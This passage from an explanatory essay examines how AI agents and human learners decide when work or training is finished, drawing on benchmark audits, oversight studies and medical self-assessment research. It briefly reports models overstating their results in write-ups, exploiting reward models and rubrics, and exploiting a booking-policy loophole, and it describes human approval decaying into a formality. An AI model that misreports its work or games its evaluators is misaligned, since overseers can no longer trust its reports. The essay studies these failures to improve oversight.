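With this feature, the person sets the standard and the second model decides whether the work meets it, so the agent can stop without anyone confirming the result. The second model can catch an agent that stops short of the condition, but it can't detect when the condition omits something the user cares about. A person who signs off can open the program, ask for more evidence, and reject work that meets the written condition but isn't what they wanted. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that separating the two roles works best for tasks with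 a verifiable end state, and that a human decision is far more important when a task needs design judgement.

### Passing tests and satisfying people

Automatic tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, and they don't rely on what the agent says. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that says it has booked a flight, where a test can check whether the reservation is in the database. But a test's definition of success can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result. The customer would probably have accepted this solution, but the airline might not have, so human acceptance depends on who has to accept the work.

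Flawed tests were one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required unstated details, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that weren't in the problem description. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

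OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their official solutions, so a high score on this benchmark could reflect memory. An answer could also be marked wrong because the test is faulty.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are so strict that they reject correct work, which could make a learner keep practising for no reason. Others check so little that they pass incomplete fixes, which could make it stop too early. Human engineers identified insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents, so the agents were less likely than people to notice the fault that leads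 to early stops.

Even a sound test may check only part of what people want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined test-passing code changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a software project, would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Passing the tests was therefore a poor signal to stop. METR points out that the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Newer agents may do better.

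FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written rubric that covers things like style and the project's conventions. Version 2.0, released in October 2026, keeps the same standard. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

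This is closer to human acceptance than tests alone, but the maintainers set the standard in advance and don't inspect every change, so the score is still a proxy. A learner trained against it could learn to satisfy the rubric without doing better work, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model did.

Research is harder to check automatically, because there may be no test of whether an answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. One recurring problem was that the agents misjudged how good research must be to be publishable.

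Epoch AI found a similar problem when it asked two models to invent a training method to rival a recent human one that they didn't know (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. Anyone relying on those write-ups would have thought the work was closer to finished than it was.

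### When approval becomes a formality

Human sign-off helps only if people examine what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions and suggests how supervision changes with experience. Users with 750 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

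Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The reasons for interruptions partly support this. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or made corrections, though in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But the figures don't show how many mistakes people missed. They also come from accounts at different stages, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

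The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments. Among business customers and others who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

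Approval rates alone can't show how carefully people check, but an Anthropic experiment gives more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone with a live database to protect.

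Approval is a formality when the reviewer's decision no longer depends on the quality of the work. In the deployment example, a perfect reviewer was worth 2. A reviewer who approved all good work but caught 17% of bad work would be worth 0.34, and one who caught 5% would be worth 0.1.

Claude Code's users seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since plans may need more changes because they involve what the user wants. But a plan also gives users more to judge than a single command does, and they see far fewer plans than prompts.

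Reviewers' beliefs about the work also affect how carefully they check it. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a prompt told reviewers that 3% of drafts contained errors, when the true figure was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews, they didn't look up any figures, and errors reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, every review included a lookup and no errors got through. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it, so errors got through because reviewers didn't look. An agent that overstates its confidence could therefore weaken the human check as well as its own.

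#### More work than people can review

Reviewers may also have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double the number of code changes per engineer with AI. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

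| Share of code changes | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many changes had no human review as before. The number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so people were reviewing more overall but couldn't keep up. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

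A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to criticise. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they note that such measures can miss defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. People did give AI-written changes some scrutiny. These changes received slightly more comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to being merged.

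#### What usage data can't settle

Anthropic sells the product it studied and decides which figures to publish. It used the approval data to explain why it was making an automated check the default in place of permission prompts. In the autonomy study, Claude itself classified the interactions, and privacy rules kept the company from inspecting the underlying conversations. The study by He and colleagues was independent of the company it examined, but the changes in review affected the whole company, so there was no similar group without AI to compare it with.

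To find out who should declare work finished, researchers would need to take similar projects, randomly assign that decision to the agent doing the work, a separate model, or a person, and then count the faults that appear over the following months. Neither the usage data nor the engineering posts include such a comparison.

### From finishing a task to finishing training

Agents that train themselves probably also overrate their own work, since grading an exercise is much like grading a finished program. Agreeing on the criteria first would probably help them too. A self-training agent's developers could set the test for readiness before practice begins, so that the agent can't lower the standard when progress slows.

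A separate evaluator is harder to apply to a learner. It can open a finished program and try every feature on a list, but a skill is a success rate on future tasks, and no list covers them all. Letting the same evaluator guide the training is also risky. In Anthropic's system, the evaluator's criticism changes the program but not the model's weights. If its verdicts became rewards, the model could learn to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, as models trained against reward models and rubrics have done. A learner that trains on one evaluator's verdicts therefore needs a different check before anyone declares it ready.

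People might be less likely to approve out of habit in training than in daily use, because they would confirm readiness once per training run rather than dozens of times a day. But they would learn little about the agent's success rate from reading its summary. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/*q* faultless audits before anyone skips review, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. That means 60 audits for an error rate of 5% and 3,000 for 0.1%, in line with the earlier table of trials. The person signing off would need to check the results of these trials and how the learner's developers chose the trials.

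Prabaker recommends watching an agent and reading its logs at first, then letting it work alone once its behaviour is reliable. This resembles the gradual handoff that Liu and van der Schaar propose. If the agent trains itself, however, its record of reliability comes from an earlier version. Further training could damage a skill that someone has already checked, so the agent would have to lose permission to work alone when it resumes training, at least until it passes the checks again.

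## What human learners show about self-assessment and outside examination

Human learners also have to decide when they have learned enough, and psychologists and medical educators have studied that decision for decades. They have compared learners who choose when to stop with learners who follow an outside rule, and doctors' opinions of their own skill with their examination results.

### Students who could drop flashcards

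People who study with flashcards often set aside the cards they think they know, to leave more time for the others. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Optimizing self-regulated study*, tested whether this helps. In the first of four experiments, 60 students spent ten minutes studying each of two lists of 20 English words with their Swahili translations. A computer went through each list repeatedly, showing each English word and then its translation. Students could remove pairs from one list whenever they liked, but had to keep all 20 in the other. They took a test on both lists, either immediately or a week later.

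The students remembered less from the list they controlled. Of the 60 students, 26 stopped early by removing every pair before the ten minutes were up, and then sat in front of a blank screen, as the instructions had warned. The other 34 recalled 33% of the list they controlled and 36% of the full list, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Overconfidence doesn't seem to have been the cause. In the second experiment, about half of the 112 students estimated their chance of remembering each pair as they removed it. Their estimates averaged 51%, and they later recalled 56% of those pairs, so they stopped studying pairs that they knew they had about an even chance of forgetting. Kornell and Bjork conclude that the students judged their memory fairly well but made poor decisions about what to do next. To decide well, a learner must also estimate how much more practice would help,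 and these students seem to have underestimated that benefit.

The result depended on which pairs the students removed. Those who said they removed easy or known pairs recalled 62% of both lists. About a fifth said they removed hard pairs, or a mixture of hard and easy pairs. They recalled 52% of the list they controlled and 70% of the full list. They seem to have given up on pairs they had enough time to learn.

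In the third experiment, the students typed each translation before seeing it, so the researchers could count correct answers. Students who meant to remove only easy or known pairs made three-quarters of their removals after at most one correct answer. They later recalled 19% of the pairs they had removed after no correct answers, 62% after one and 88% after two. The second correct answer may not have caused all of the last increase, because the pairs that students answered correctly twice may have been easier to begin with.

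The fourth experiment compared the students' decisions with fixed rules. The table leaves out students who ran out of pairs.

| Who removed the pairs | Recall, list with removals | Recall, full list |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 65% | 67% |
| The computer, after one correct answer | 21% | 44% |
| The computer, after two correct answers | 50% | 56% |

Only the loss in the second row was statistically significant, and that row covers just eight students. Still, an outside rule is not an improvement if its standard is too low.

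### Why easy recall misleads

A student's memory of a translation will fade, and recalling it again is a good way to strengthen it. Another round can still seem pointless, because a student who has just recalled the translation will almost certainly recall it again a few minutes later. Kornell and Bjork suggest that students think of a test only as a measurement and overlook that recall strengthens memory. Removing flashcards from the stack also means the remaining ones come round sooner and are easier to recall, which can make students think they have learned more than they have.

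Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, showed that people can misjudge what they will remember later when they rely on how easily they recall it now. Students answered 20 trivia questions and estimated their chance of remembering each answer when they later had to list all their answers on a blank sheet. They gave the highest estimates to the answers they had found fastest, which were the ones they were least likely to list. A long search for an answer makes the occasion more memorable, which helps when there is no question to prompt recall. Quick recall is usually a good sign, but the students relied on it for a kind of test where it wasn't.

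What people are holding in mind can also mislead them about what they will remember later. Krasnoff and Souza (2024), in *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later*, showed people coloured objects in groups of two or four and asked how well they would remember each colour later. People remembered colours from the groups of two better at first and predicted that they would remember them better later, but group size made no difference on the later test.

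People predict their own recall much more accurately if they wait before judging. In an experiment by Nelson and Dunlosky that Krasnoff and Souza describe, people studied word pairs and predicted which ones they would recall. The correlation between prediction and recall was 0.38 when they predicted immediately after seeing a pair, and 0.9 when they saw other pairs before predicting. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) reports a later meta-analysis that found average correlations of 0.42 for immediate predictions and 0.75 for delayed ones. After a delay, people have to retrieve the answer from long-term memory, as they will on the test. The advantage shrinks if they can see the answer while predicting.

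The delay may not fully explain why delayed predictions are more accurate. Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, point out that people often test themselves before making a delayed prediction. If they succeed, the practice strengthens that memory, which helps make the prediction come true. This complicates the claim that people become better judges of their memory, but a student deciding which cards to keep benefits either way.

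### How well doctors judge themselves

Doctors in many countries choose much of their own continuing education, which assumes that they know what they need to learn. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the evidence for this assumption. The review screened 725 articles and found 17 studies that compared the self-ratings of doctors or similar professionals with an outside measure, such as an examination, a simulated patient or an audit of records. Of the 20 comparisons, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and 7 showed a positive relationship.

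One of the 13 had 93 clinicians rate their confidence in injecting a knee joint and then inject a model knee. The more confident ones tended to do slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.25. In another, 17 family doctors with extra training in children's palliative care named what they needed to learn. They recognised gaps in their medical knowledge but missed 8 of the 11 most important needs that researchers found in their diaries. The missed needs concerned matters such as ethics and communication. One of the positive results was that doctors who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox were better at it.

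A count of this kind can make self-assessment look worse than it is, because small studies often miss weak relationships. One study of 67 family doctors found a weak positive correlation of about 0.2 between self-rated knowledge and test scores, but a study of that size needs about 0.24 for statistical significance. Davis and colleagues also found many flaws in the studies' methods, and only one study reported that the outside assessor didn't know the self-ratings. The reviewers couldn't combine the results into a single estimate because the measures varied too much.

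Several of the studies found that the least skilled doctors judged themselves least accurately. Fraundorf and colleagues explain that checking an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it, so someone who has learned the wrong rule will make the mistake and then fail to notice it. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, because if every doctor claimed to be average, the worst would overrate themselves most. The same is true of the overconfidence of weaker AI models.

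More recent reviews are slightly more favourable. Fraundorf and colleagues, whose review is not systematic, conclude that self-assessment predicts doctors' performance weakly to moderately and that doctors are often overconfident. One reason is poor feedback. After a wrong diagnosis, a patient may recover anyway, go to another doctor or die, and the first doctor may never learn of the mistake.

Deciding what to work on next, or whether to answer one question, seems to be easier than deciding whether one is competent overall. In experiments that Fraundorf and colleagues describe, participants lost money for wrong answers but could decline to answer. When the researchers later made them answer everything, they were much more likely to be wrong on the questions they had declined. In the laboratory, people who chose what to study learned more than people who gave every item equal time, although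 a meta-analysis found little or no such benefit in classrooms.

Training can make self-assessment more accurate. *Educational interventions that improve the accuracy of self-assessment in health professions* (Wiseman, Spencer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies with 3,127 participants. Scoring guides improved accuracy in 11 of 14 studies, and reviewing a video of one's own performance improved it in 5 of 12. But greater accuracy may not lead to more learning. The scoping review *Self-assessment* concludes that it doesn't improve performance or lifelong learning. One reason, the flashcard experiments suggest, is that even a learner who knows how much it has learned can stop too soon.

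### Granting independence by degrees

Hospital supervisors grant trainees independence one task at a time, rather than relying on trainees to declare themselves ready. This practice is called entrustment, and each task, such as taking a patient's history or performing a gastroscopy, is an "entrustable professional activity". *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes these activities, which describe the work, from competencies, which describe the learner. A trainee can therefore be ready for one activity and not for another.

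Independence also comes in degrees. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* uses a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the supervisor doesn't trust the student to perform the task. At the next, the student may do it with the supervisor in the room. At a higher level, the supervisor may be elsewhere but double-checks every finding, and at the highest, the student works unsupervised. Supervisors choose a level by asking how far they would trust the student with the next patient, so the rating covers future work as well as past work.

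The level of supervision can change with the case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student taking the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student do this alone and report back, but might want to be present if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain. Higher stakes raise the threshold for letting the learner act alone, as in the earlier calculation for live systems.

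A full description of an activity also covers what could go wrong, what evidence a formal decision needs, and when permission to do it alone expires. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* applies the method to occupational therapy and lists the expiry date as one of eight required parts. An AI agent's permission to work alone could also have an expiry date.

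Too much supervision is harmful too. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* points out that unsupervised work can endanger patients, but that trainees with too little autonomy learn more slowly and take longer to become independent. It also reports that trainees' autonomy varies widely.

### How reliable the supervisors are

Some of that variation comes from the supervisors. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* analysed the ratings trainees received for examining patients' stomachs with a camera. Differences in the trainees' ability accounted for only 31% of the variation in ratings. Another 8% came from some assessors being stricter than others, 18% from assessors' subjective views of particular trainees, and 43% from differences between cases.

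Averaging several ratings reduces the noise. If *a* assessors make *n* observations in total, divided equally among them, the reliability of the average is

31 / (31 + 26/*a* + 43/*n*),

where 26 is the sum of the two percentages that depend on the assessor. Reliability is the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects real differences between trainees. The study required at least 0.70.

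| Assessors | 1 observation each | 3 observations each | 20 observations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Six assessors who each watch one procedure are more reliable than one assessor who watches 20. A single assessor's reliability can't exceed about 0.54, however many procedures they watch, because their leniency and personal views never average out. Only 12% of the trainees had enough observations from enough assessors to reach the threshold.

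*There is no "too small" for frequent workplace-based assessment*, a study of trainees in anaesthesia, found that a reliable rating took at least 12 assessments by four supervisors. Trainees and supervisors disagreed about the right level of supervision in 33% of cases, and the trainees tended to rate themselves as slightly less ready for independence than their supervisors did. So human learners aren't always more confident than their supervisors, at least when the ratings have no practical consequences, as in this study.

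Reliability figures also can't reveal leniency that all assessors share. If every supervisor rated every trainee one level too high, the ratings would be just as reliable, but hospitals would let trainees work alone too soon. Agreement between trainee and supervisor doesn't rule this out either. In one study that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 22 new doctors' ratings of their own basic skills agreed well with their supervisors' ratings but did not correlate significantly with their performance in a structured examination.

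Unreliable examiners also make self-assessment look worse than it is. If trainees knew their own ability perfectly, their self-ratings would still correlate at only about 0.56 with the ratings of a single assessor whose reliability was 0.31, because 0.56 is the square root of 0.31. Many of the studies in the review by Davis and colleagues used more standardised measures, so unreliable examiners probably explain some of the poor results, but not all.

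### Which findings apply to other learners

The benefits of delay and repeated recall depend on how human memory works. A language model with fixed weights forgets nothing in a week, so waiting would not improve its self-assessment. Answering a question doesn't strengthen its skill either, unless it then trains on the result. The closest equivalent to a fresh memory is text in the model's context window. A model that has just read a worked solution can repeat it, so a test of what it has learned should take place in a new session without that text. If the model will have the same notes when it does the real task, it should have them in the test too. Fraundorf and colleagues make the same point about doctors, who may mistake what they can look up for what they know, and recommend that self-assessments allow only the reference works doctors will use in practice.

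Other findings don't depend on memory. Any learner that checks its work with the same knowledge it used to do the work tends to miss its mistakes, which may be one reason AI agents so often overrate their results. Any learner can also know its current success rate and still misjudge how much more practice would help. A learner that never hears about its failures can't correct its opinion of itself, whether it is a doctor whose patients go elsewhere or an agent whose users approve its work without looking at it.

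The same reliability calculation applies to AI systems. But while a hospital has trouble observing enough cases, since each one needs a patient and a supervisor's time, an AI agent can often attempt thousands of test tasks. This makes differences between cases much easier to average out. The examiner's own errors remain, and using several copies of one model as examiners would help little. The calculation assumes that assessors' errors are independent, and copies are likely to miss the same things.
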